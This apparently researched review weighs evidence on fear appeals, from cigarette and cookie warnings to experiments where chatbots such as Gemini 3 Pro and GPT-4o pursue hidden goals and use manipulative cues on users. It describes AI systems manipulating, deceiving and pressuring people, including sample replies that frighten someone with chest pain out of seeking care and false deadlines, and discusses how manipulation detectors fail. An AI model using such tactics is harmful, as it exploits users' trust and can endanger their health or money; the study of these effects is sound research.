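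Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021) ran a longer trial, reported in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, with daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, some of them received specially made packs with images such as a gangrenous foot and a hole in a smoker's throat (described in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers*). These smokers thought more about quitting, but they did not quit more often or smoke less. Brewer and colleagues had recruited smokers whether or not they were ready to quit, so their pictures may mainly have prompted people who already wanted to stop.

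Researchers can measure smoking better by watching people smoke than by relying on self-reports. Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, asked 100 young waterpipe users to smoke for 45 minutes with a pictorial warning on the device and for 45 minutes without one. With the warning, they puffed less and took in less toxic material. However, people may smoke more cautiously in a laboratory when someone has just put a health warning in front of them.

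The largest effect was on a much easier choice. Ebert, Ackermann and Bearth (2022), in *When information security depends on font size*, asked 1,486 people in Britain to compare the usability of two websites, one of them a fictitious shop selling sex toys. On arrival, visitors saw a banner asking them to accept or decline cookies, the files that websites use to track people. Some banners also had a red warning to press "Decline".

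The serious version warned about session replay, a real practice in which a site records visitors' mouse movements and keystrokes, and about the sharing of that data with other companies. The mild version described something harmless. Ebert and colleagues also varied the text size.

| Warning on the banner | Share who declined cookies |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Serious threat, small letters | 40% |
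| Harmless threat, large letters | 42% |
| Serious threat, large letters | 61% |

A warning about a harmless threat in small letters made no significant difference. Across the warnings, making the threat serious multiplied the odds of declining by 1.96 (d of about 0.37). Making the letters larger had at least as large an effect, multiplying the odds by 2.14.

Everything else about the banner made declining easy. It took one click, the two buttons were equally visible, and the banner mentioned no benefits of accepting. Real websites often hide the decline button, so the same warning might have less effect there.

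### Cost, delay, repetition or an action that works

The studies that found an effect differ from the others in several ways at once.

| Frightening message | What researchers measured | Cost of the action | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cookie warning in large letters | Declining cookies | One click | One visit | 61% against 22% |
| Pictures on cigarette packs | Trying to quit | High | Four weeks | 40% against 34% |
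| Graphic packs for smokers not ready to quit | Quitting or smoking less | High | Three months | No effect |
| Gloomy climate text | Willingness to share a fact | Almost none | One survey | 12.1% more |
| Gloomy climate text | Work to plant trees | Several minutes of dull work | One survey | Apparently fewer trees |
| Loss-framed COVID-19 advice | Asking for information | One click | One survey | No clear effect |
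| Road safety messages | Intentions and simulated speed | Slower journeys | Laboratory studies | No clear effect |

Messages probably work better when the action they encourage takes little effort, and the cookie and climate results fit this well. But low effort is neither necessary nor sufficient. The pictures increased attempts to quit smoking, which is among the most demanding actions in the table. Loss framing did not increase requests for information about COVID-19, although asking for it took as little effort as declining cookies.

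The delay between warning and decision is an even weaker explanation. Smokers saw the pictures as they reached for a cigarette, and visitors to the shop had to choose before they could go on, so both groups saw the warning at the moment of decision. But participants in the climate study could start planting trees within minutes of reading the gloomy text, and the laboratory drivers didn't wait long either. None of these studies compared an immediate choice with a delayed one, so they can't show how quickly the effect of a frightening message fades.

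A single cookie warning worked, while three months of graphic packs did not make reluctant smokers quit, so repeating the message is neither necessary nor sufficient. Whether people have to repeat the action may matter more. Safe driving has to be kept up, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found smaller effects for repeated actions than for one-time ones. But quitting smoking also takes repeated effort, and the pictures had some success with that.

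These results are best explained by whether people had an available action that would remove the danger. Declining cookies ended the tracking on that site, and quitting reduces a smoker's own risk, but eight trees will not stop climate change. This agrees with the finding that response efficacy makes fear appeals more persuasive. The road safety results fit less well, because slowing down is both possible and effective, though drivers may not believe that they are the ones who need to do it. The COVID-19 experiment provides little evidence on this point because both groups received the same four remedies.

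Attention, rather than fear, could also explain these results. In the cigarette and cookie trials, the frightening message was also more conspicuous than what the comparison group saw. In the COVID-19 experiment, the two versions looked alike, and the more alarming one changed almost nothing except anxiety. If the effects came mostly from attention, a frightening sentence would have less effect on someone who is already reading closely.

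There are so few studies, and they differ in so many ways, that any of these explanations could be partly right. A direct test would give everyone the same threat and randomly vary the action they are asked to take. For example, some savers could get a button that moves their money, and others a form to fill in and post.

### Fixed messages and mostly good advice

All of these messages were fixed, so a smoker who looked at a picture and thought "I have tried to quit four times" got no reply. Someone talking with the smoker could have answered that objection, or noticed that the smoker worried more about a child's health than their own. These trials therefore don't show how much more a frightening message could achieve if its sender adapted it to each reader, or how much more resistance a persistent sender would provoke.

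Most of the advice in these studies was also in the reader's interest, and much of it was familiar. Smokers have usually heard many times that they should quit, and some want to, so a warning can work by prompting a decision they had nearly made. Someone who uses fear to push people into a bad investment has to overcome their existing preferences, so the effect could be smaller. It could also be larger, because people have had years to get used to warnings about smoking but may be unprepared to resist a warning about a danger they have never heard of.

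Researchers can't ethically run a large trial that frightens people into harming themselves, so the closest evidence here is the cookie banner with the harmless threat. Its warning, in large red letters, raised the share of people who declined from 22% to 42%. This shows that a warning can change what people do when the safe action is one click away, even if the danger is trivial. It doesn't show that a false alarm could make people give up something they value, because people lost nothing by declining and many may have had their own reasons to prefer it.

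## What this research predicts for fear used in conversation

If findings about leaflets, films and cigarette packs apply to chatbots, some frightening replies should change what people do, while others should have no effect or backfire. Each prediction below comes with a result that would refute it. DeepMind has already published its main finding, so a prediction deserves no credit just for matching it. The estimates here come only from older research.

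### How a conversation differs from a leaflet

Most fear appeal experiments were about health, as were four in five of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed. The topic seems to matter. In their analysis, the average effect was 0.55 for cancer and 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight, but only 0.13 for driving and 0.06 for environmental and social concerns. They had no separate category for money. Tannenbaum and colleagues found similar averages for health and other topics, so whether the topic matters is still an open question. Even so, a prediction about savings should probably start nearer to 0.1 or 0.2 than to 0.5.

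Most of the advice in fear appeal studies was good for the reader, who usually had little reason to distrust its source. Bad advice from a chatbot should therefore be less persuasive, though users' trust in chatbots varies.

But a cost that comes later may get little attention. In an experiment on website designs that confuse or pressure users, Strahilevitz and Jamie Luguri offered 3,777 American adults a data protection plan of doubtful value (Strahilevitz, 2022, *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*). The first month was free, and the plan then cost either $8.99 or $38.99 a month. At the low price, 19.8% accepted, compared with 17.3% at the high price, a difference that could be due to chance.

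A chatbot can also respond to what the user says or does, which should raise the effect. The best evidence for this comes from passwords. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2022), in *Do Security Fear Appeals Work When They Interrupt Tasks?*, tested different messages on the sign-up page of a real website for computer wallpaper. Virginia Tech's *Study* (2023), the university's account of the research, describes four versions, which the site assigned at random to 427 new users:

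- no feedback on the password
- an ordinary password-strength meter
- a short warning with a detailed list of guidelines
- a warning with a live estimate of how long an attacker would need to crack the password

The live warning led to passwords 39 times stronger than the fixed warning did. If strength means cracking time, that gain is worth about one more character, since adding a random lower-case letter multiplies cracking time by 26 and adding a random character drawn from digits and letters of either case multiplies it by 62. The meter did not lead to stronger passwords. *Enhancing password security through interactive fear appeals* reports the same pattern among 354 users in 65 countries, but it appears to be an earlier version of the same project rather than an independent replication.

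The result may not carry over fully to a chatbot. The live estimate also showed people that the remedy worked, because they could type another character and watch the cracking time rise. This evidence of response efficacy could explain much of the gain. Vance and colleagues argue that interactivity helps most when a warning interrupts another task and people would otherwise ignore it. A saver who has asked a chatbot about savings is already paying attention.

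Two smaller studies provide little evidence that interactivity in general makes fear appeals more effective. In *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* (Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022), students read a frightening story about drinking at a house party. Of these students, 61 chose what the main character did and 62 read without making choices. Those who chose felt more control over the story, but they felt no more able to limit their drinking and had no stronger intention to do so. Most students were already confident that they could drink less, which left little room for improvement.

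*Using Serious Games for Antismoking Health Campaigns* compared a computer game with a brochure among 72 student smokers. Some saw a young face that smoking had aged, and others saw only the young face. The aged face seemed to strengthen intentions to quit in the game and weaken them in the brochure, but the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. The setting may also have affected the results, because the players came to a laboratory while the readers took part online.

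None of these studies let people object in their own words and get an answer. The ability to answer objections may be a chatbot's greatest advantage over a leaflet, but the size of that advantage is unknown.

A chatbot can also frighten someone in one reply and reassure them in the next. Some experiments have found that messages that move from fear to hope persuade better than messages that stay frightening. However, *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* compared facts alone, facts with a threat, and facts with a threat followed by hope, and found that unvaccinated students had similar intentions to get the HPV vaccine in all three groups. But the messages did not produce clearly different emotions, so the study was a weak test of whether moving from fear to hope persuades better.

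### Personal dangers, immediate action and persistence

Making a danger personal should increase the effect, because susceptibility seems to change behaviour more than severity does, but the increase is likely to be small. *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?* (French, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) examined nine systematic reviews of studies that told people their own risk of disease, using genetic tests, scans or risk calculators. None of the reviews found strong or consistent effects on smoking, drinking, diet or exercise.

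Some of the effects also faded. In one review, smokers who received genetic results were 1.55 times as likely as others to have quit after two to six months, but only 1.03 times as likely at the last follow-up. One of the few clear successes was telling smokers their "lung age", the age of a healthy person whose lungs work as well as theirs. Smokers who were told their lung age were about twice as likely to quit, but a breathing test without this comparison had no clear effect.

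Few of these studies tried to raise efficacy. French and colleagues cite other research in which making people feel more at risk had an average effect of 0.23 on behaviour, and 0.45 when efficacy also rose. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* also reports limited evidence that tailoring health information only to a person's risk factors changes behaviour. A chatbot would probably gain more from learning why a saver hasn't switched accounts than from calculating exactly how much they could lose.

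Letting people act immediately should also help. In the cookie and password experiments, people could respond to the warning within seconds. A chatbot that can open an account has the same advantage over one that tells someone to visit a bank next week.

Persistence is harder to predict. In Strahilevitz's other experiment, people learned that they had been signed up for a data protection plan and could accept or decline it. Some saw a plain choice, while others saw a mild design that made declining less obvious and described it as not wishing to protect one's data. An aggressive design added as many as three screens of text with countdown timers, then asked people to confirm their refusal.

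| | Plain choice | Mild pressure | Aggressive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, counting people who left as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Left the survey | Not reported | 1.5% | 11.1% |

Aggressive pressure made more people angry and drove more of them away, but it still got more people to accept. Anger in a transcript is therefore poor evidence that pressure has failed. But the website made refusing slower than accepting, so some people may have given in just to finish. Chatbot users can ignore a reply, change the subject or close the window, so persistence should work less well on them.

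### False deadlines

A false deadline adds a second danger to a fear appeal by suggesting that the remedy may disappear. The saver is now warned about both losing money to inflation and missing the account that would have protected it. Most of the relevant evidence comes from marketing, where the only danger is usually missing an offer.

*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) found that time limits raised people's intention to buy by 0.34 on average (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.53). The effect was 0.02 for practical products and 0.63 for products that people think hard about before buying. A savings account is both, so one average predicts almost no effect and the other a much larger one. Both averages are imprecise, since the lower is based on six results and the higher on nine. Most of the experiments on buying intentions used hypothetical purchases.

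*A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity* found that people were more likely to buy when scarcity came from high demand, but not when it came from limited time or quantity. Oruc's dissertation, which pooled scarcity experiments, found that products seemed scarcer when a salesperson made the claim than when an experimenter did, and when the limit was on quantity rather than time. "Only a few accounts left" might therefore be more convincing than "this offer ends tonight".

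A false deadline does not always make people angry. One version of the data protection offer congratulated people on being selected, told them to act fast and said the offer would expire in 60 seconds. People who saw this version were in a better mood than those who saw the plain offer. But that deadline came with good news, and the same deadline after a frightening warning might feel more like pressure.

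Deadlines may also work by preventing second thoughts. In two of the early experiments, milder messages held up better than frightening ones against later counter-arguments. A saver who has to decide tonight may decide before hearing any. If so, a deadline should have the most effect when the user can act during the chat, and little when the action takes several days.

### Predictions by tactic

The table gives the share of people expected to act after the frightening reply, assuming that 10% would act after the comparison reply. The figures in brackets are the same predictions expressed as d. Confidence is a judgement about how surprising the refuting result would be.

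| Tactic | Comparison reply | Share who act | Confidence | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague doom with no action | Calm reply on the same subject | 6–13% (−0.3 to 0.15) | Medium | 16% or more act |
| Personal danger plus one easy step said to work | Calm reply with the same step | 12–16% (0.1 to 0.3) | Medium | No gain, or a loss |
| The same with a false deadline | The same frightening reply without a deadline | 10–14% (0 to 0.2) | Low | A loss, or a rise to 20% or more |
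| Fear with commands | The same warning, worded politely | 8.5–10% (−0.1 to 0) | Medium | More people act, or fewer than 7% do |
| More fear after the user objects | Dropping the subject | 7–10% (−0.2 to 0) | Low | More people act, even when those who leave count as refusals |
| Fear tied to a costly or repeated action | Calm reply recommending the same action | 10–13% (0 to 0.15) | Medium | A gain as large as for an easy step in the same experiment |
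| Fear of acting, with advice to do nothing | Calm reply that leaves the choice open | 6–8.5% (−0.3 to −0.1) | Low | No fall in the share who act |
| A terrible situation with every way out denied | Calm reply about the same situation | 6–12% (−0.3 to 0.1) | Low | 14% or more act |

These ranges are judgements based on the pooled results. For an easy step, the upper limit of 0.3 comes from the factorial experiments, in which threat added 0.31 when efficacy was high. The lower limit allows for weaker effects in the general population and outside health. The range is lower for demanding or repeated actions because fear had little effect on driving and tree planting. *Threat appeals in health communication* is a partial exception, since it reports that messages that aroused fear and raised efficacy had a positive effect on young male drivers.

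The predictions apply to averages over many replies. Individual messages vary so much that a single reply that backfires would not refute them. A small experiment would not refute them either, because researchers would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 14%.

### When the harm lies in doing nothing

Researchers who test fear appeals usually want people to act, so they count an appeal as a failure if it frightens readers but they do nothing. But doing nothing may harm someone with chest pain or someone living with a violent partner. A chatbot could frighten such people into doing nothing by making action seem dangerous or useless.

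A chatbot that tells a person with chest pain, "If you go to hospital, they could keep you for weeks and you might lose your job," is making an ordinary fear appeal in which the recommended action is to stay at home. Staying at home requires no immediate sacrifice, takes no skill and prevents a hospital stay, so self-efficacy and response efficacy are high without any reassurance from the chatbot. Rogers's and Witte's theories both imply that this appeal should work at least as well as a fear appeal that recommends one easy step.

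A chatbot's warning about losing a job might work less well if the person is already more afraid of a heart attack. The chatbot would then have to overcome one fear with another, which ordinary fear appeal experiments don't test.

The chatbot might instead say, "By the time people feel this kind of pain, treatment rarely helps." This message presents the illness as a danger and treatment as unlikely to help. Witte's model predicts fear control, so the person may try not to think about the pain and never call a doctor. They may have put off thinking about treatment rather than decided against it.

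The evidence for this kind of paralysis is weak. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, frightening messages that described the recommended action as difficult had an average effect of 0.09 (−0.05 to 0.23), so they did not clearly stop people from acting. However, the experiments still recommended an action. A chatbot discouraging someone from leaving home can leave out the recommendation and answer each hopeful question with another reason to give up.

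The possible harm is greatest where most people would otherwise seek help. The larger of the two imprecise estimates from the factorial experiments for threat without efficacy is −0.31. An effect of that size would lower the share of people who act from 10% to 6%, a loss of four people in every hundred, but would lower a share of 60% to 46%, a loss of fourteen. The same tactic could therefore matter a great deal for urgent medical care, even if it hardly matters for savings accounts, which few people switch in any given week.

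Evaluators would miss this harm if they counted only the people who take some new action. They would need a comparison group that discusses the same problem with a calm chatbot, and a count of how many people in each group seek help. They would also need to follow up with people who leave early, because those people may not have called a doctor either.

Researchers could test the mechanism without risking anyone's health by giving participants a small refund to claim. One group would talk to a chatbot that exaggerates the dangers of claiming it, a second would talk to a chatbot that says claims never succeed, and a third would have a calm conversation. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group claimed the refund.

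### The two savings replies

The savings reply that offers no remedy is close to vague doom, although the danger it describes is specific and personal. It should have about the same effect on savers' decisions as a calm remark about inflation. Any difference will probably fall in the upper half of the predicted range, because most savers already know that they could open another account.

The reply that recommends an inflation-linked account combines a personal danger with one easy step and an assurance that the step works. If 10% of savers would move their money after a calm recommendation of the same account, about 12–16% would probably move it after this reply. Most of its advantage over the reply without a remedy probably comes from the extra sentence about the account.

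Researchers could test this by writing calm versions of both replies and randomly assigning savers to one of the four versions. The prediction fails if frightening wording increases switching more than naming the account does, or if the frightening reply leads more savers to switch when it names no account.

Small differences in wording would change the prediction. "You must move it today" should slightly reduce the share who switch, while "the account closes to new savers at midnight" might increase it a little or have no effect. Advice to cut spending every month should work less well than advice to move the money once. Telling savers that every alternative to cash is a trap could stop some who had been about to switch.

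If the chatbot had made up the loss of a fifth, both original replies would count as appeals to fear under DeepMind's definition, whether or not they offered a remedy. The average effect of such replies could therefore be close to zero even if the one with the easy step worked as predicted.

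## Experiments in which chatbots try to change decisions

The finding that people followed Gemini 3 Pro less often when it appealed to fear comes from nine experiments with 10,101 people. Akbulut and colleagues ran one experiment for each combination of topic (public policy, finance or health) and country (Britain, the United States or India). In each, they randomly divided people into three groups of similar size:

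- One group talked to a manipulative chatbot. It had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use manipulative cues.
- Another group talked to a goal-only chatbot. It also had a hidden goal, but its instructions did not ask for manipulative cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The remaining people read cards that favoured one side.

Both chatbots ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and every conversation had at least five exchanges. In the policy experiments, people considered a national issue, such as whether British police should use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided a sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they compared a powerful supplement with a gentler one.

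Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. People who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards counted as having changed sides if they crossed the midpoint, so a move from 51 to 49 was enough. People who already leaned the same way, or were exactly neutral, counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

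Participants then had two chances to act on their final view, one of which meant giving up part of a bonus. The petition they could sign, for instance, always supported that view. The experimenters had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

The paper's counts give these shares:

| Topic | Outcome | Manipulative chatbot | Goal-only chatbot | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
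| Policy | Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy | Strengthened their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy | Donated part of a bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance | Strengthened their view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance | Staked part of a bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
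| Health | Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health | Strengthened their view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health | Gave up a bonus for a trial pack | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy and finance, both chatbots changed beliefs more than the cards did. The chatbots changed behaviour less reliably than beliefs. Of the six actions, only signing a petition and staking a bonus were significantly more common after a conversation than after the cards.

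Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but much of that ranking comes from the cards it was compared with. Among people who already leaned the chatbot's way, the manipulative version strengthened the views of 59% in health and only 49% in finance. The chatbot looks more effective in finance because the finance cards did so badly. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, strengthened views about as often as the manipulative chatbot did and more often than the goal-only one. The manipulative chatbot still led significantly more people to switch sides than the cards did.

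People also rated the health chatbots as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be a side effect of the model's safety training on health topics.

### Which cues went with more or less change

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked their automated judge only on that topic. The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of the manipulative chatbot's replies and 8.8% of the goal-only chatbot's. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning, which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group or unfairly blaming it.

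The researchers then correlated the presence of each cue in a conversation with the four policy outcomes, leaving out cues with 150 or fewer observations. Users' beliefs and behaviour changed less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. Their beliefs changed more in conversations where the chatbot maligned others, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. According to a footnote, the team corrected these results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data, so older summaries of the study may not match the current version.

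The paper does not correct the correlations for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes would make 32 correlations, of which one or two would look significant by chance even if no cue had any effect. A single coincidence is unlikely to explain the results for fear, because the pattern covers both belief and behaviour. But all four outcomes come from the same conversations, so they are not four independent confirmations.

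The automated judge's reliability is a bigger worry. It was 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled. But on a harder set of replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. The raters rejected about three in ten of the cues it reported.

The lay raters may not have been right, though. Experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, and their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the lay raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

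Random mistakes by the judge would normally weaken a correlation, but systematic ones could create one. DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear requires exaggeration or invention, so the judge has to assess whether, for example, a warning about false matches in facial recognition is exaggerated. If it flags blunt but accurate warnings more often on some issues than others, and people are harder to persuade on those issues, appeals to fear will seem to be correlated with failed persuasion.

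### How fear could look harmful without having any effect

The chatbot chose when to use fear, and it had little reason to frighten people who already agreed with it. In an invented example, 500 users are receptive and 500 are resistant, and 60% of the receptive users and 20% of the resistant ones change their minds whatever the chatbot does. If the chatbot uses fear with 10% of the receptive users and 40% of the resistant ones, 28% of the users it frightens change their minds, compared with 44% of the rest, so fear looks counterproductive even though it has no effect.

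| Users | Conversations with fear | Changed their minds | Conversations without fear | Changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 50 | 30 | 450 | 270 |
| Resistant | 200 | 40 | 300 | 60 |
| All | 250 | 70 (28%) | 750 | 330 (44%) |

In this example, fear has no effect on anyone, yet 28% of people change their minds when the chatbot uses fear, compared with 44% when it doesn't. The correlation between fear and change is −0.14. An evaluator who saw only the bottom row might conclude that fear backfires.

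The same pattern can make an effective tactic look ineffective. If fear raised every user's chance of changing by ten percentage points, 38% would change in conversations with fear, still fewer than the 44% without it. Fear would have to add 16 points for the two rates to be equal.

Akbulut and colleagues removed the crudest form of this problem from their belief outcomes by separately analysing people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position and those who already leaned towards it. But someone who starts at 5 out of 100 is much harder to move across the midpoint than someone who starts at 45. The length of the conversation could matter too, since people who argue for longer give the chatbot more chances to use fear.

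Differences between countries and issues could also explain why fear was associated with less change. Americans strengthened their policy views more often than Britons did, and some policies are easier to attack with a frightening story. If chatbots used fear most where people were least willing to change their views, fear would be associated with less change even if it had no effect.

Selection explains the results for the other cues less easily. If the chatbot used all manipulative tactics more often when people resisted, maligning and doubt should also have been associated with less change, but they were associated with more. One possible explanation is that different users invite different tactics. Someone who complains about the media gives the chatbot an opening to cast more doubt on the media, and may already partly agree with what it says. This explanation is speculative, as is the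 claim that fear itself put people off.

### Comparing the two sets of instructions

The experimenters did randomise whether the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, which affected fear. These instructions more than tripled the share of policy replies with a cue. If manipulative cues generally drove people away, the manipulative chatbot should have persuaded fewer people than the goal-only one.

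Before rounding, its share was higher on all 12 outcomes in the table. Most of the differences were tiny. Only three were statistically significant, and none of those was for an action: strengthened views in finance, strengthened views in health, and changed sides in health. The same people supplied several of the outcomes, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be.

A rough calculation for the policy conversations shows how large a backfire the comparison can rule out:

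1. If each conversation had five replies and cues were spread evenly, 84% of conversations with the manipulative chatbot would contain at least one cue (1 − 0.697⁵). For the goal-only chatbot the figure would be 37% (1 − 0.912⁵), a gap of 47 points.
2. Suppose a conversation with a cue was 16 points less likely to change someone's side, as in the invented example. The manipulative chatbot should then have changed about 0.47 × 16 ≈ 7.5 points fewer people's sides.
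3. It changed about 3 points more, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 9.

Manipulative cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would make the gap in step 1 smaller. If the gap were half as large, the expected loss would be just under 4 points, still slightly outside the interval. So manipulative cues as a group probably did not cause a backfire of that size.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of fear, because maligning and doubt might have offset any persuasion lost by using fear. The instructions also changed more than the cues, since they told the goal-only chatbot not to deceive. The manipulative chatbot may therefore have gained from false claims that the judge did not count.

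### What randomising fear would settle

A better experiment would randomize the use of fear instead of letting the chatbot choose when to use it. Whenever a user objected, the chatbot could write two replies with the same facts and recommendation, one calm and one frightening, and the user would see one of them at random. Resistant users would then be equally common in both groups, so a difference between the groups' later decisions would be an effect of the fear.

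Researchers would have to compare people by the reply they were randomly assigned, including those who left right after it. They should also check that the frightening reply contains no extra information, or they could mistake the effect of a new fact for the effect of fear. If 40% of people would follow the chatbot after a calm reply, researchers would need nearly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% after a frightening one.

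Such an experiment would show whether fear helped or hurt on average after an objection. To learn why, researchers would also have to vary what people are told about the remedy, as in the factorial studies of leaflets. Half of the frightening replies would assure people that the recommended action works, and half would leave this out.

It would not remove the limits of a laboratory study, which also apply to DeepMind's results. King cautions that what people did in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict what they would do in the real world.

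### A hidden aim with and without taught tactics

A smaller experiment also separated a chatbot's aim from its tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to rate four options in imagined situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a close friend. One option was good for the person and three were harmful. Participants then talked with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated the options again.

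Some people got a neutral agent that tried to help them. Others got an agent with a hidden aim. It scored 100 points for steering them to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two harmful options and none for the good one. A third group got an agent with the same aim and a list of established manipulation strategies.

| Moved to a harmful option | Neutral agent | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and taught strategies |
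|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28% | 61% | 60% |
| Emotional decisions | 13% | 42% | 42% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 36% and 62% for the first two financial groups, but the effect of the hidden aim is large whichever pair is used.

Giving the agent a list of strategies seems to have added nothing. However, each of the six groups had only about 39 people, who made three decisions each, so the margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative agents is at least 13 points. The strategies could have helped or hurt a fair amount. The agent without the list was also given the person's personality traits and told to consider their vulnerabilities, so it may have come up with similar tactics anyway.

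The result provides little evidence about fear because the taught agent used pleasant tactics more often than guilt trips or urgency. It tried to make people feel good in 30% of its replies about money and 46% of those about emotional problems. It used guilt trips in 2% of replies about money and 5% of those about emotional problems, and urgency in 3% and 0.3%, respectively.

In the study's financial conversations, 29% of people who met the taught agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the untaught agent and none for the neutral one. The groups were small, so the first two figures represent about 11 people and 5 people. If the difference is real, obvious tactics made people more suspicious without making them noticeably harder to persuade. Most still called the agent helpful.

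All of these choices were hypothetical. A person who says they would buy a worse fitness tracker has not spent any money on it.

### Whether detecting manipulation predicts belief change

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether counting the manipulative passages in a transcript shows how much harm to expect, using 1,035 conversations from a data set called PUPPET. British and American participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data, and discussed it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 exchanges. The model sometimes had a hidden incentive, either harmful to the user (such as promoting unnecessary spending) or beneficial.

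People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average change was 3.3 points, but the median was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22, so many people's ratings hardly changed while some changed a lot.

Shen and colleagues ran several existing detectors of manipulation and persuasion on the transcripts. Nearly all of the scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs moved. For example, the correlation was −0.02 for a detector of mental manipulation and 0.04 for one developed for courtroom dialogue. Only a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was had a significant correlation, at 0.14.

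This agrees with DeepMind's finding that a chatbot can use many more manipulative cues without changing many more minds. It is not separate evidence about fear, because the tests scored manipulation as a whole. The main outcome also measured how far people moved, but not in which direction. If frightening replies pushed some people ten points towards the chatbot's view and others ten points away, both groups would count as having moved by ten.

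Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change directly. Four models were given the transcript and the person's first rating, and their predictions correlated with the actual change at about 0.4 to 0.5. Part of this success may come from the user's own messages, since a message like "I hadn't thought of that" hints at a change. Such predictions could help identify people whom a chatbot has influenced, but they wouldn't show which tactic influenced them.

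### Facts as a rival explanation

Fear may have little to do with how chatbots persuade people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of factual information in a model's replies mattered more than the model's size or how well it personalised its arguments. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland and likewise found that chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

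This suggests another explanation for DeepMind's result, which is that passages about disaster may take up space in a reply that useful facts could have filled. Fear would then be associated with less belief change even if it didn't put people off and wasn't used mainly in difficult conversations. This would also help explain why the goal-only chatbot did nearly as well as the manipulative one in policy conversations, since both could fill their replies with arguments. Researchers could check this by counting the factual claims in replies with and without fear.

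The explanation works less well for behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether people signed real petitions with their name and email address, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British participants, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

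In the earlier experiment, chatbots told to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots given other instructions. But their effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the later experiment, the factual strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures.

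The later experiment also comes closer than DeepMind's to testing emotional tactics, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,000 people to each strategy.

| Strategy | Increase in petition signing |
|---|---|
| A free choice from all the strategies | 23.7 points |
| Making a specific plan to act | 21.2 points |
| Small commitments leading to larger ones | 20.6 points |
| Arousing empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 points |
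| Imagining regret at not acting | Between 16.2 and 20.6 points |
| Evidence that individual actions have results | Between 16.2 and 20.6 points |
| Appealing to the person's identity | Between 16.2 and 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

None of these strategies used fear. Outrage makes people want to confront someone, while fear makes them want to escape. Appeals to regret are closer to fear because they warn people about an unpleasant result of doing nothing, but that result is a feeling rather than a danger. Neither emotional strategy backfired or did much better than the others. If fear had similar effects, it would get slightly more signatures than facts, and the choice of tactic would matter much less than whether people had the conversation.

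More surprisingly, evidence that actions have results was not among the three best strategies here, although such evidence, known as response efficacy, about doubled the average effect of frightening leaflets. Perhaps it matters less when a message hasn't first frightened people, as Witte's model implies. Or perhaps signing a petition is so easy that people don't need much assurance that it will work.

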